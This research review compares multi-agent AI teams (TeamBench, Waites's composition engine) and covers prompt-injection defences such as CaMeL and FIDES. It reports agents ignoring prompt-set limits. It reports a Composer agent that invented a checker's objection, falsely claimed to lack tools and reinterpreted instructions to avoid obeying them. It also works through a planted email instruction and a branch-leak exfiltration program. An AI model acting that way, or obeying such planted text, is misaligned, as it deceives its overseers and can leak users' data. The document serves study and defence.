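These Verifiers approved nearly half of the faulty work. The grader judged 28% of all submissions and 43% of the approved ones to be sound, so an approval was weak evidence that the work was sound. A rejection was much more informative, because 95% of the rejected submissions were faulty. A company that used such a Verifier to release payments would be acting on its approvals, which are less reliable than its rejections.

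The false acceptance rate excludes 942 runs that ended without a verdict. Some hit software errors or ran out of time, and in others the Verifier never finished its turn. If each one counts as a faulty submission that the Verifier rejected, the rate falls to 22.3%. This credits the Verifier with rejections it never made, but a system that requires approval would not release the work in those runs, so the lower rate is the better guide to how much faulty work gets through. The higher rate describes the Verifier's judgement when it does reach a verdict.

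The grader can also be wrong, so some of these false acceptances may have been correct. Kim and colleagues audited the 90 leaderboard tasks and kept 57, each with a known solution that the grader accepts. On those tasks the Verifiers' false acceptance rate was 38.7%, which is lower but still high.

Three models also judged 285 runs independently. Their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.74 when they could see the grader's verdict and 0.07 when they could not. The models had mostly been repeating the verdict they were shown, and a reviewer that can see an earlier approval may do the same.

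The Verifier's permissions probably contributed to its errors, since it had no way to run a test. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, verifiers that wrote and ran check programs accepted 3.5% of failed outcomes, compared with 31.7% for models that judged directly. The verifiers that ran programs also accepted fewer valid outcomes (77.8% compared with 98.6%). TeamBench could have let the Verifier test a copy of the code in a sandbox without letting it change the original.

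A team might do better without a Verifier this lenient. Kim and colleagues report that removing it raised the average score across 155 tasks, but those runs all used Gemini 3 Flash, the worst of the three Verifiers. An earlier chart on the project's website, covering 147 tasks, shows a tie at 0.592 with and without the Verifier.

Results for other models vary. In Heng's reanalysis of TeamBench's published runs for six models on 28 tasks, removing the Verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. On the leaderboard, removing it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 28.9% to 1.1% but raised GPT-5.4's from 27.8% to 34.4%. Claude Haiku approved most of the faulty work it saw, so losing its judgement can hardly explain so large a drop. Runs without a Verifier may fail for some other reason, such as a missing verdict file, so it is unclear whether these Verifiers helped.

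The Reviewers in *Beyond Division of Labor* had the opposite fault. They often refused to submit answers to an outside evaluator, which would have told the team if an answer was wrong and given a hint. For one model, Yang, Thakur and colleagues kept the same prompts but submitted the team's answer after every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. The share of wrong first answers that the team went on to correct rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. A strict reviewer can therefore keep a team from correcting its mistakes when a reliable outside check is available, but payments usually have no such check until after the money is sent.

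### Where teams helped and where they hurt

Across the 155 tasks, a full team scored an average of 0.5 points out of 100 more than a Solo agent, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). Kim and colleagues then sorted the tasks by the Solo agent's score. On the fifth of tasks where the Solo agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points higher. On the fifth where it did best, with Solo scores of at least 0.90, the Verifier's interventions lowered the score by about 10 points.

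Part of this pattern would appear even if teams and single agents were equally good. A Solo agent's score varies from run to run, and a task on which it did badly by chance is likely to land in the lowest group. The team's score on that task will then tend to look better by comparison, and the reverse happens in the highest group. Sorting the tasks by one set of Solo runs and measuring the gain against another set would remove this effect. Without that correction, 15.7 points is probably too high an estimate of what teamwork adds on hard tasks.

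Individual runs show how a team can help or hurt. In the multi-language build, only the specification showed which of three folder layouts was correct. The Planner passed this on, the Executor followed it, and the Verifier rejected two broken attempts before the team succeeded. On a bug from the web framework Django, a Planner and an Executor scored 0.33 without a Verifier. When a Verifier was included, it asked for an unnecessary safeguard, the Executor broke a test trying to add it, and the score fell to 0.25, the same as a Solo agent's.

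On average, only 21% of the tokens that Kim and colleagues classed as critical to the specification survived the relay from the Planner to the Executor. A token count may miss requirements that an agent put in different words, but this still looks like a lot to lose for the sake of compartmentalisation, especially as adding a Planner to a team without one raised the average score by only 2.4 points. In the payment system, the equivalent would be a releasing agent that receives the amount but not the supplier's request for payment after delivery.

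Dividing tools between the roles worked better. In five tasks, the Planner had a specialised analysis tool, such as a security scanner. Full teams scored 60.6% on average, compared with 44.9% without the analysis and 36.7% for a Solo agent. Five tasks are too few to generalise from, and all the runs used Gemini models.

Mixing providers saved some money. The best of the 27 teams, with a Gemini Planner and Claude Haiku in the other two roles, passed 26.7% of its runs at a total cost of $20.52, while an all-Claude Haiku team passed 22.7% for $39.58. The pass rates differ by three runs out of 75, so the lower cost is a firmer result than the higher pass rate. An all-OpenAI team passed 18.7% for $2.09. Teams were slightly more successful on average when their Verifier was a model that approved less faulty work. Across the nine teams that used each Verifier, the average pass rate was 19.3% with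 GPT-5.4 Mini, 17.4% with Claude Haiku and 15.8% with Gemini.

In all of these comparisons, the team uses more computation than the single agent, making two to three times as many model calls. TeamBench lists a comparison with equal computation as still pending. Telling the Solo agent to plan first, or to work in two phases, didn't improve its score.

Cost remains a concern with newer models. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 agents cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent on a coding benchmark, and their scores differed significantly from the single agent's in only one of four settings. Those teams divided up the work but didn't have TeamBench's enforced roles, so the result concerns the value of using a team, not of enforcing roles.

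### People in the same roles

Kim and colleagues also ran a study in which 18 people completed 40 sessions. In 12 sessions, one person worked alone; in 17, one person worked with two agents; and in 11, three people took the three roles under the same access limits.

People working with agents mostly just approved the result. Their median session lasted 3 minutes and involved two actions, compared with 26 minutes and 39 actions for the all-human teams. Of the 17 mixed sessions, 16 ended in approval, but only 4 passed the grader. A company that adds a person to a chain of agents as a safeguard might get only a quick approval with little checking.

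The all-human teams approved all 11 of their submissions, and none passed the grader. The zero is probably too harsh, because the researchers couldn't fully recreate the test environment when they regraded the work, and the median submission satisfied 83% of the checks. Still, human Verifiers don't seem to have been stricter than the models. Only 4 of the 32 participant surveys named missed verification as a main cause of trouble, while 17 named time pressure and 14 named information that another role held.

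People may still be better than agents at coordinating. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of human developers solved 9 of 10 tasks under restrictions on coordination, while agents under the same restrictions solved 3 of 10. This suggests that splitting a task reduces agents' performance more than it has to.

### How far the results carry over

The benchmark limits each agent's turns, and the agents communicate through files. A longer exchange might have let the Executor ask about missing requirements, which would reduce the losses in the relay. Kim and colleagues tried four other team arrangements, including one in which verification comes first, but they compared prompted and enforced roles only in the team of Planner, Executor and Verifier. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and the Verifiers were their providers' smaller models, so current reviewers may well approve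 faulty work less often.

A more basic limit is that the comparison did not test the teams under attack. Some tasks contain misleading code, but no outsider planted instructions for the agents, and no agent had a reason to deceive another. The Verifiers that tried to edit code were most likely trying to help. An Executor trying to get bad work approved could write a false test log, and the Verifier could not rerun the test to check it.

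## Restricting what each agent can read in a document-writing system

TeamBench's containers mainly limit what each role can do to the work. In the Perseverance Composition Engine, Waites's document-writing system, the more important limits are on what each agent can read. One of the two reviewers can't open the source documents.

Waites adopted this design after limits set in prompts failed. In an early prototype that wrote cover letters and CVs for job applications, prompts told each agent to use only certain categories of document, but the agents could see the others, and their tool descriptions showed this. The agents often ignored the instruction, however strongly Waites worded it, so Waites moved the limits into the software that supplies the documents. Waites gives no counts, but the account fits Uppala's finding that models sometimes choose visible tools that the prompt prohibits.

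### Labels and listing functions

Each document has a label that determines which agents can read it.

| Label | Contents | Open to the Critic? |
|---|---|---|
| PUBLIC | Background for every agent | Yes |
| CANDIDATE | Source material | No |
| DRAFT | The Composer's drafts | Yes |
| FEEDBACK | Both reviewers' reports | Yes, going by its tools |
| CRITIC | Material for the Critic alone | Yes |
| ARCHIVE | Records of past work | Not normally |

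Agents find documents by calling functions that each list the documents with one label. The Composer writes the drafts and the Corroborator checks their facts, so both have the function that lists CANDIDATE documents. The Critic, which scores the writing, doesn't have it. Waites describes a second barrier in the database, which filters documents by label and would reject any request from the Critic for CANDIDATE documents.

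Four other agents do supporting work. The Concierge discusses the job with the user and writes a specification, the Commutator decides which agent should handle it, the Curator catalogues documents, and the Compressor summarises message histories that have grown too long. All of them ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, which are old by late-2026 standards.

### One cycle of drafting and review

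For example, an engineer who belonged to a team of twelve might need a cover letter. The Composer reads the engineer's CV, some notes and the job advert, and writes a letter claiming that the engineer led the team. The Corroborator compares the letter with the CV and returns the verdict FABRICATED, with an explanation. It is prompted not to accept "mostly verified" facts, so it sends the whole letter back if even one claim is unsupported.

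The Composer corrects the claim, and the Corroborator marks the new version SUBSTANTIATED. Only then does the Critic receive the letter, along with the specification. It gives a score from 0 to 100 and up to 1,000 words of comments. If the score is below a threshold, usually 85, the Composer revises the letter using all the feedback so far, and the new version goes back to the Corroborator. The system accepts a draft only if

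Corroborator's verdict = SUBSTANTIATED and Critic's score ≥ 85

The repeated fact-check is essential because the Corroborator is the only one of the two reviewers that protects against factual errors. If the Critic's feedback is that the letter lacks impressive achievements, the easiest fix is to invent one. The Critic can't tell an invented achievement from a real one and may even raise the score.

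"Fabricated" here means that the Corroborator found at least one claim that the supplied documents don't support. That claim might still be true, and a false claim copied from a supplied document would count as substantiated.

### Why hide the evidence from a reviewer?

Suppose a letter to an employer says that the applicant transformed the team's testing, and the notes behind the letter contain figures showing that failures fell by half. A reviewer who has read the notes knows the claim is well founded and may not notice that the letter gives the employer no reason to believe it. Waites argues that evaluators who have seen the evidence reason backwards, concluding that the text is adequate because support for it exists. A reviewer who has only the letter is in the employer's position and should be a better judge of whether it persuades.

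This is plausible, since people have a similar problem when proofreading their own explanations, but the system's results don't test it. In the February draft, Waites supports the idea with research by Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin on single-blind and double-blind peer review. That research concerns bias from knowing who wrote a paper, which is different from bias from knowing the paper's evidence.

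Blinding also has a drawback, because the Critic can't detect what a draft leaves out, such as a prize mentioned in the notes but not in the letter. The Corroborator could detect the omission, but its job is to check the claims in the draft. An accurate but badly one-sided summary could therefore pass both reviews.

A single agent could also score the draft blind and then fact-check it, if the software withheld the sources until it had recorded the score. This would compartmentalise information by time instead of by role. Waites maintains that a single agent can't do both jobs well, but hasn't compared the two-agent design with this one.

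### How source material could still reach the Critic

Without the listing function, the Critic cannot open a source document, but other documents can contain the same content, most obviously the Corroborator's feedback. To explain why a claim fails, the Corroborator usually has to describe what the source says, and the system stores that explanation as a FEEDBACK document.

Waites's descriptions conflict on whether the Critic can read feedback from the Corroborator, the fact-checking agent. In the draft of February 1, 2026, the Critic reads only drafts and does not see the corrections the Corroborator required. The finished paper gives the Critic a function that lists feedback documents, but its appendix restricts the Critic to documents labelled PUBLIC or CRITIC. The function might return only the Critic's own earlier reviews. To settle the question, a tester could put a made-up code word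 in a source, have the Corroborator quote it in a rejection, and check whether the Critic can retrieve it.

Source material can also reach the Critic through the Concierge, which can read every document and writes the specification that the Critic reads. Users can relabel finished work as PUBLIC, which makes any source material it quotes available to the Critic in later projects.

An information-flow system such as ADEPT would have caught these routes, because the Corroborator's report would inherit the secrecy level of the sources. But the draft would inherit it too, leaving the Critic with nothing to review, so the system needs an exception for drafts. The exception is harmless here because the Critic is supposed to know what the eventual reader will know, which includes the draft. If the aim were to keep the sources secret, showing the Critic the draft would leak information from them.

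*A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, March 2026) rebuilds the cycle in a programming language called plumbing. Before a run, the compiler checks that each agent's output has the right form for the next agent's input. No channel carries the sources to the critic, and Waites describes this separation as "a consequence of the types, not an instruction in a prompt".

However, the critic's input has three fields: the verdict, the draft, and a free-text commentary from the checker. If the checker wrote that page 2 of the CV confirms a team of twelve, the comment would pass the compiler's checks but reveal the source's contents to the critic. Passing only the draft to the critic would prevent this leak.

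In the plumbing example, the checker and the critic each output a copy of the draft along with their judgement, and the system releases the critic's copy. If the models generate these copies themselves, the critic could change a sentence after the fact-check, and type checking would not catch the change. The system should release the version that the checker approved.

### Results from 474 projects

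Waites reports on 474 projects, all of them run while the paper was in preparation. One was still active when the analysis took place.

| Measure | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 327 (69.0%) | 474 projects |
| Failed | 86 (18.1%) | 474 projects |
| Aborted | 60 (12.7%) | 474 projects |
| Judged fabricated | 381 (52.0%) | 733 documents |
| Average gain in Critic's score | 24.9 points (95% interval 20.3 to 29.6) | 98 projects |
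| Average cost when completed | $0.29 | 327 projects |

Projects took 4.3 iterations on average, but the paper bases this figure on 98 projects in one place and 154 in another. The apparently very low cost excludes failed projects. Dividing the total bill of $149.22 by the 327 completed projects gives about $0.46 each. Waites puts the total nearer $500 including planning conversations and development, or about $1.53 per completed project. None of these figures includes the time of the person who supervised the work throughout.

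Waites interprets the near-even split of verdicts as a sign that the Corroborator was exercising real quality control, since it neither approved nor rejected everything. But a coin toss would also give a near-even split. The share of drafts that a fact-checker rejects depends on three quantities:

share rejected = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of drafts that contain an unsupported claim, d is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of sound drafts that it wrongly rejects. If 52% of drafts were faulty, a perfect checker would reject 52% of drafts. If only 30% were faulty, a checker that caught 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly rejected 40% of sound ones would also reject 52% (0.24 + 0.28). Telling these cases apart requires drafts whose faults are already known. TeamBench had a grader that established this for code, but there was no equivalent here.

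Of the 167 projects with verdicts, 94 had both substantiated and fabricated documents, which Waites takes as evidence that the Composer was correcting its errors. That may be true, but the loop repeats until a draft passes, so even random verdicts would often produce some rejections followed by an approval.

The closest thing to an accuracy check is a set of six projects in which the Composer tried to describe the system's memory features. The Corroborator rejected all six. Some of its objections were specific and useful. For example, it objected that no tool existed for a search the draft described as routine. The finished paper treats every rejection as correct because the documentation didn't support the claims.

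In an epilogue to the February draft, written without the system's help, Waites is less satisfied, saying that evidence for the features was "in fact available" in the system's behaviour but the fact-checker failed to recognise it. The agents could not agree afterwards on what had happened, and Waites had to overrule the Critic to settle the account. The rejected features may have been present in the system but unsupported by the documents, so the number of false rejections depends on whether the Corroborator was supposed to check the documents or the system.

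### What the Critic's scores measure

The 24.9-point gain has a similar weakness, because the Critic both advised the Composer and scored the result. The Composer could have learned what this Critic scores highly without writing anything that a human reader would prefer, and no outside readers scored the documents.

The stopping rule also inflates the measured gain. If a draft never improved and its score varied randomly around 75 with a standard deviation of 10, each reading would have about a 16% chance of reaching 85, and five readings would have a 58% chance of reaching it at least once. Because the loop stops at the first such score, the project would appear to have improved. Some of the observed gain is probably genuine, since the Composer was responding to specific complaints, but the scores alone can't show how much.

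The 98 projects are only about a fifth of the total, and they are the ones that went through complete review cycles. A gain measured on them may not apply to projects that failed or that the user abandoned.

Waites also presents the gain as a 79% improvement in quality. This figure is the average of the projects' percentage gains, so it gives great weight to projects that started with low scores. A project that rises from 28 to 92 counts as a 229% gain, while one that rises from 70 to 90 counts as 29%.

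The Critic's score is supposed to estimate the chance that a reputable peer-reviewed journal would accept the document, but its accuracy is doubtful. Nobody compared the scores with editors' decisions, and one of the highest went to a document explaining why the Composer would not write what the user had asked for.

### From fabrication to refusal

That document came from a project to summarise a literature review. The source turned out to be the transcript of a partly failed search and contained only titles, authors and short snippets. The user wanted themes and conceptual frameworks, but the source didn't contain enough to support them.

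| Draft | What the Composer wrote | Corroborator | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | Fabricated | None |
| 2 | Noted the problem and asked for clarification | Fabricated | None |
| 3 | A plain bibliography | Substantiated | 28 |
| 4 | A refusal with four alternatives | Substantiated | 85 |
| 5 | The refusal, developed into a way to prevent such failures | Substantiated | 92 |

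Waites describes the move towards honest refusal as "neither instructed nor individually incentivised", but the prompts make it hard to accept that the move was not instructed. All the agents share instructions to acknowledge uncertainty instead of fabricating, and the Composer's prompt also forbids fabrication. An agent that is forbidden to invent things but can't complete its task without doing so has few options besides refusing. The Composer was not instructed to offer four alternatives, so that part may be new.

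The Critic gave the refusals 85 and 92 and the bibliography 28. Waites's own explanation is that this scoring made refusal the best option, which is an incentive in the ordinary sense. Another possible cause is that Anthropic had already trained these models to be honest.

The order of the drafts doesn't fit the story perfectly either. The Composer was already honest in draft 2, when it pointed out the problem and asked for clarification. The Corroborator still returned FABRICATED, apparently because the draft contained nothing to substantiate. Asking for clarification was sensible, but the shared instructions also let only the Concierge ask the user for it.

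Draft 3 shows how blinding an agent can lead it to misjudge a document. The Critic couldn't see the source, so it judged the bibliography as a poor literature review, although a bibliography may have been the most useful document that the source could support. The Critic changed its view only after reading the explanation in draft 4. It then called the refusal "institutional design working correctly", using the vocabulary of the paper that the system was helping to write.

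This overlap makes the cause harder to identify. The system had access to theories of institutional design and drafted the paper's evaluation of itself. According to the repository record for the February draft, the system asked for a case study on honest refusal after Waites supplied the draft as a reference, so the agents may have been acting out an idea they had just read.

Waites points to an earlier project in which the agents had not read those theories. The user asked for a correction stating that the Concierge remembers a conversation within a session. Waites reports that the first draft made the correction and the fact-checker approved it. In the next three drafts, the Composer invented an objection from the fact-checker, claimed to lack tools it had used before, and reinterpreted the instruction to avoid following it. The fact-checker rejected all three. It approved the fifth draft,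 in which the Composer said that the code contradicted the requested correction and asked whether this was a test of its obedience.

The fact-checker deserves some credit in this project because it spotted the invented objection by consulting its own history. The Critic plays no part in the account, so the project provides no evidence for blinding. The fact-checker also gave two approvals that are hard to reconcile. It first accepted that the Concierge keeps its memory during a session, then accepted that the code shows it does not. At least one of those approvals was probably wrong. The user had received the requested correction, but later drafts removed it.

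### The experiments that would settle it

Waites proposes comparing the system with a single agent that writes and checks everything, and with a version that keeps the separate roles but states the reading limits only in their prompts. Waites predicts that the system with enforced limits will detect fabrication better and improve quality more than either alternative, and accepts that if this prediction fails, the case for institutional structure would be weaker.

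These comparisons would leave out the most direct test of blinding, which is to give the Critic the sources and keep everything else the same. Without that test, a difference between the full system and a single agent could come from having a separate fact-checker, from the extra computation or from the blind Critic. If prompted limits worked as well as enforced ones, the Critic might have obeyed its prompt, so the result would be weak evidence about whether blinding helps. TeamBench's comparison of prompted and enforced roles doesn't test this either, because its Verifier could read the specification and the work in both versions.

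The measurements would have to change too. Researchers could plant unsupported claims in some drafts and leave others sound, then count the Corroborator's false acceptances and false rejections. If they counted only false acceptances, a version that rejected everything would appear excellent at detecting fabrication. They could also ask readers to rate the quality of the documents without knowing which version produced each one.

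Waites also wants to repeat the work with other companies' models and in fields other than document writing. Waites predicts that the 52% rejection rate and the pattern of improvement will recur across models of similar ability. But the rejection rate is a poor target, because a more careful Composer should produce fewer unsupported claims. Waites estimates that the whole programme would take two person-years plus computing costs.

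Waites's later publications don't report these comparisons. The typed version of the cycle comes with working software but no measurements of document quality. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes an agent that denied its history had been summarised while the summary was in its context. Adding a count of past summaries to the context corrected the answer. The composition system has a related weakness. Its Compressor summarises histories that reach 75% of the model's limit, and if a summary drops one of the Corroborator's corrections, the Composer could repeat the error.

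A later release of the software, version 0.1.1, keeps the blind Critic and the usual threshold of 85, according to *Perseverance Composition Engine*, its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI). The release adds instructions for an evaluation harness, but the page gives no results. The labels and reading permissions are now set in a policy file, so it would be easy to run the missing comparison by giving the Critic access to the sources.

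## Keeping untrusted text away from agents that can act

Waites hid source documents from a reviewer so that it would judge each draft as an outside reader would. Hiding text can also protect an agent that has powerful tools, because an agent can't obey a planted instruction that never enters its context. This protection is harder to provide when the agent needs other information from the same text.

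Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the new accountant's address in an email about the handover and send accounts.pdf to it. The email quotes an outsider's message containing a line that tells the assistant to forward the user's last ten emails to an outside address. An ordinary agent would have the request and the planted line in the same context, along with tools for reading and sending mail, so it might carry out both. Training makes this less likely, but isolation is meant to keep the system safe even when a model follows the planted instruction.

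### Separating the planner from the reader

Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, but has no tools. An ordinary program runs the tools and passes material between the models. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain the pattern with a very similar task. The assistant would work as follows:

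1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks for the email. The program fetches the email, stores it as EMAIL and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the program to have the quarantined model find the accountant's address in EMAIL.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns some text, which the program stores as ADDRESS.
4. The privileged model requests that accounts.pdf go to ADDRESS, without seeing what ADDRESS contains.
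5. The program fills in the stored text and sends the file.

The planted line now reaches only the quarantined model. If that model outputs a request to forward ten emails, no emails go out, because the program treats its output only as the value of ADDRESS. The line can't add a step to the plan or change which file the assistant sends.

The line can still do serious harm by changing the address. If it causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as the accountant's, the program sends the accounts to the attacker. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use.

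How well the separation works therefore depends on the task. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, examined 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data of simulated assistants. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan beforehand is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan could already contain the call the attacker needed, such as a payment, and the attacker only had to change its details.

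### Recording where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses those remaining cases. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program before any untrusted text arrives. For the accountant's file, the program might be:

```
email = read_email("accountant handover")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", email)
send_file("accounts.pdf", to=address)
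```

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, tags each value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy for sending files might require that the recipient's address come from the user or the address book. This address came from an email, so the interpreter would refuse the call or ask the user to confirm it.

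The information in these tags has to come from outside the model. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove this in *Conflux*. Suppose an authorised colleague and an attacker each write an email with exactly the same words. A fixed rule that considers only the text and the user's request must treat the two emails alike, so it either lets the attacker act or stops the colleague.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose a rule that allows an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission to perform it. Whoever wrote the handover email influenced the address, so they would also need permission to send the accounts. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that the rule stops people from gaining permissions through an agent if the record of who influenced each action is complete. They have not yet tested it on tasks that change anything.

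### Combining labels and checking a call

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, uses two labels. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, an integrity label marks each value as trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label lists the people who may read it. When the agent derives something from two values x and y, the labels combine as follows:

integrity(x, y) = trusted if x and y are both trusted, otherwise untrusted

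readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the user and the accountant may read the accounts, and the user and a colleague may read the email, then only the user may read a summary of both. The early system ADEPT combined secrecy levels in much the same way.

It is hard to tell which parts of a language model's context shaped a given output, so FIDES gives each output the combined label of everything in the context. If the planner read one untrusted email, all its later output would be labelled untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES hides a tool result in a variable whenever reading it would make the context untrusted. The planner might see the email's date but not its body. It can open the variable if it has to, but its later tool calls then carry the untrusted label.

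Before sending anything out, FIDES can apply this secrecy check:

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

Every recipient must be on the list of permitted readers. If ADDRESS contains the attacker's address, the check blocks the call, because the attacker is not permitted to read the accounts. If it contains the accountant's address, the call goes ahead only if somebody has already listed the accountant as a reader. The check limits the damage from manipulation but does not prevent it, since planted text could still cause the file to be sent to the wrong permitted reader.

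FIDES can also require that a trusted context produced both the call and its arguments. That integrity check blocks the file in either case, because ADDRESS comes from an untrusted email even when it is correct. A builder can relax the check for some arguments, for example by allowing untrusted text in the message body but still requiring a trusted recipient. This would help if the user had typed the address and wanted to send the accountant a summary of the email, but not when the assistant has to look up the recipient.

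### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged with equal weight for each area, and the number of successful attacks in a separate test.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
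|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The checks account for the perfect security result, since an ordinary agent with checks also stopped every attack. Hiding text in variables lets the agent do some of the work that the checks would otherwise prevent, raising the average from 41.9% to 50.0%, still 34 points below the unprotected agent's average.

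A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES had a task completion rate 16 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent with checks, compared with 8 points higher with GPT-4o. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that brought untrusted data into its context. The policy itself causes other failures. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity check is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, as ones where the right action depends on what the agent reads.

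The zeros also depend on favourable labelling. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to work out which fields an attacker can reach, and an attack through a field it wrongly marked as trusted could pass the checks. The researchers also excluded a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, such as calls that the checks had blocked and harmless messages that the policy allowed.

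CaMeL's reported cost is smaller. It completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. But Garby and colleagues found a much larger cost when they reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. They compared it with Randori, an agent of their own whose checks are always on. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

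| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no checks | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, with checks | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, with checks | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 430 of 432 |

The test used only 16 different tasks, so the 95% intervals on completion extend about 20 to 27 points either way, and Randori's lead over CaMeL without checks is weak evidence that it completes more tasks. The drop in completion when CaMeL's checks were on is more convincing, because a second model showed a similar drop, from 34 tasks to 18. The attack figures for CaMeL exclude runs that did not finish.

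Randori completes more tasks because its plan can endorse an untrusted value, which means relabelling it as trusted. The planning model chooses what to endorse before it receives any outside data. It could endorse ADDRESS, for instance, because the user asked for the address in that email. Without endorsement, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

Endorsement also explains the two successful attacks on Randori. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Removing endorsement blocks both the attack and the legitimate task, because labels can't distinguish a genuine instruction from a forged one when both arrive by the route the user chose to trust. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks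 their system is meant to stop.

In CaMeL's one failure without checks, the plan itself broke the isolation of untrusted text. The user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. This gave the file's author control over the agent's actions.

### When a branch reveals a secret

A program can reveal a secret without copying it anywhere. If it sends an outsider the number 1 when the accounts show a loss and 0 when they show a profit, the outsider learns whether the company lost money. A check on the message's own label would let the message through, because neither number is secret.

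*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that this kind of leak affects a simplified dual-LLM agent with tags like those in CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which Dongol did not analyse. It tags a value with the conditions that led to it, so the 1 or 0 would inherit the secrecy of the accounts.

Tracking conditions in this way can still miss a leak. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL blocks an email sent directly from a branch on a secret, but not one sent by a program like this:

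```
profit = True
loss = True
if accounts.balance < 0:
    profit = False
if profit:
    loss = False
if loss:
    send_email("outsider", "hello")
```

If the company made a loss, the program sets `profit` to False and marks it as secret. It then skips the line that would change `loss`, so `loss` stays True and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the company made a profit, `loss` becomes False and no email goes out. The outsider can learn the secret because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a line that changes the variable runs. Computer scientists have known of this problem since the 1970s.

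Each run reveals only one bit, but CaMeL retries after a failed attempt, and the code that controls retries is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

By design, FIDES does not prevent such leaks. It stops secret data from flowing directly into a public message, but an observer may still infer something about the secret from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues argue that closing this gap would essentially prohibit an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after calling one that might read a secret.

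### What the proofs cover

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, to address branch leaks. Every value has a label, as does the conversation with the model. While a program is in a branch that depends on a secret, the interpreter stops it from adding to a public conversation. CaMeL's interpreter has no equivalent rule for variables. Such a rule would have stopped the email above.

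Their main theorem concerns two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets. A model's output is partly random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of what an observer without access to the secrets would see. If both runs are certain to finish, the probabilities are identical. Otherwise, they can differ only by a limited amount:

difference ≤ (q₁ + q₂) / 2

q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each run never finishes, including when the checks stop it. The difference is half the sum of the gaps in probability over all outcomes. If 2% of one set of runs and 4% of the other never finish, the difference is at most 3%.

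The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and it holds even if the model obeys every planted instruction. Lean, a proof assistant, checked the proof, which applies to the interpreter that actually runs the agents. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes by the people who label the data and attach checks to the tools. It also treats tools and data as part of the program, not as outside services.

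The theorem still allows a small leak through runs that stop early, so careless retries would be a problem. Randori therefore tests its plan on invented data until the plan works, and only then runs it on the real data. Error messages from these tests can't contain real secrets or planted text.

A separate theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't undo the protection of secrets. If the plan endorsed a forged ADDRESS, the call would pass the integrity check, but a secrecy check could still stop it from sending the file.

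A rule that secrets must never affect what outsiders see is too strict for many useful assistants. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. Dongol proposes a weaker standard called relative security, which compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and checks but never obeys planted instructions. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker can use it to tell two possible secrets apart only if some input to the reference agent would reveal the same difference.

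The meeting assistant can meet this standard even if a planted line makes it reveal the calendar, because the attacker could have learnt the same information by sending a genuine meeting request. The assistant would fail if a planted line made it reveal a password reset code, since no request makes the reference agent reveal one.

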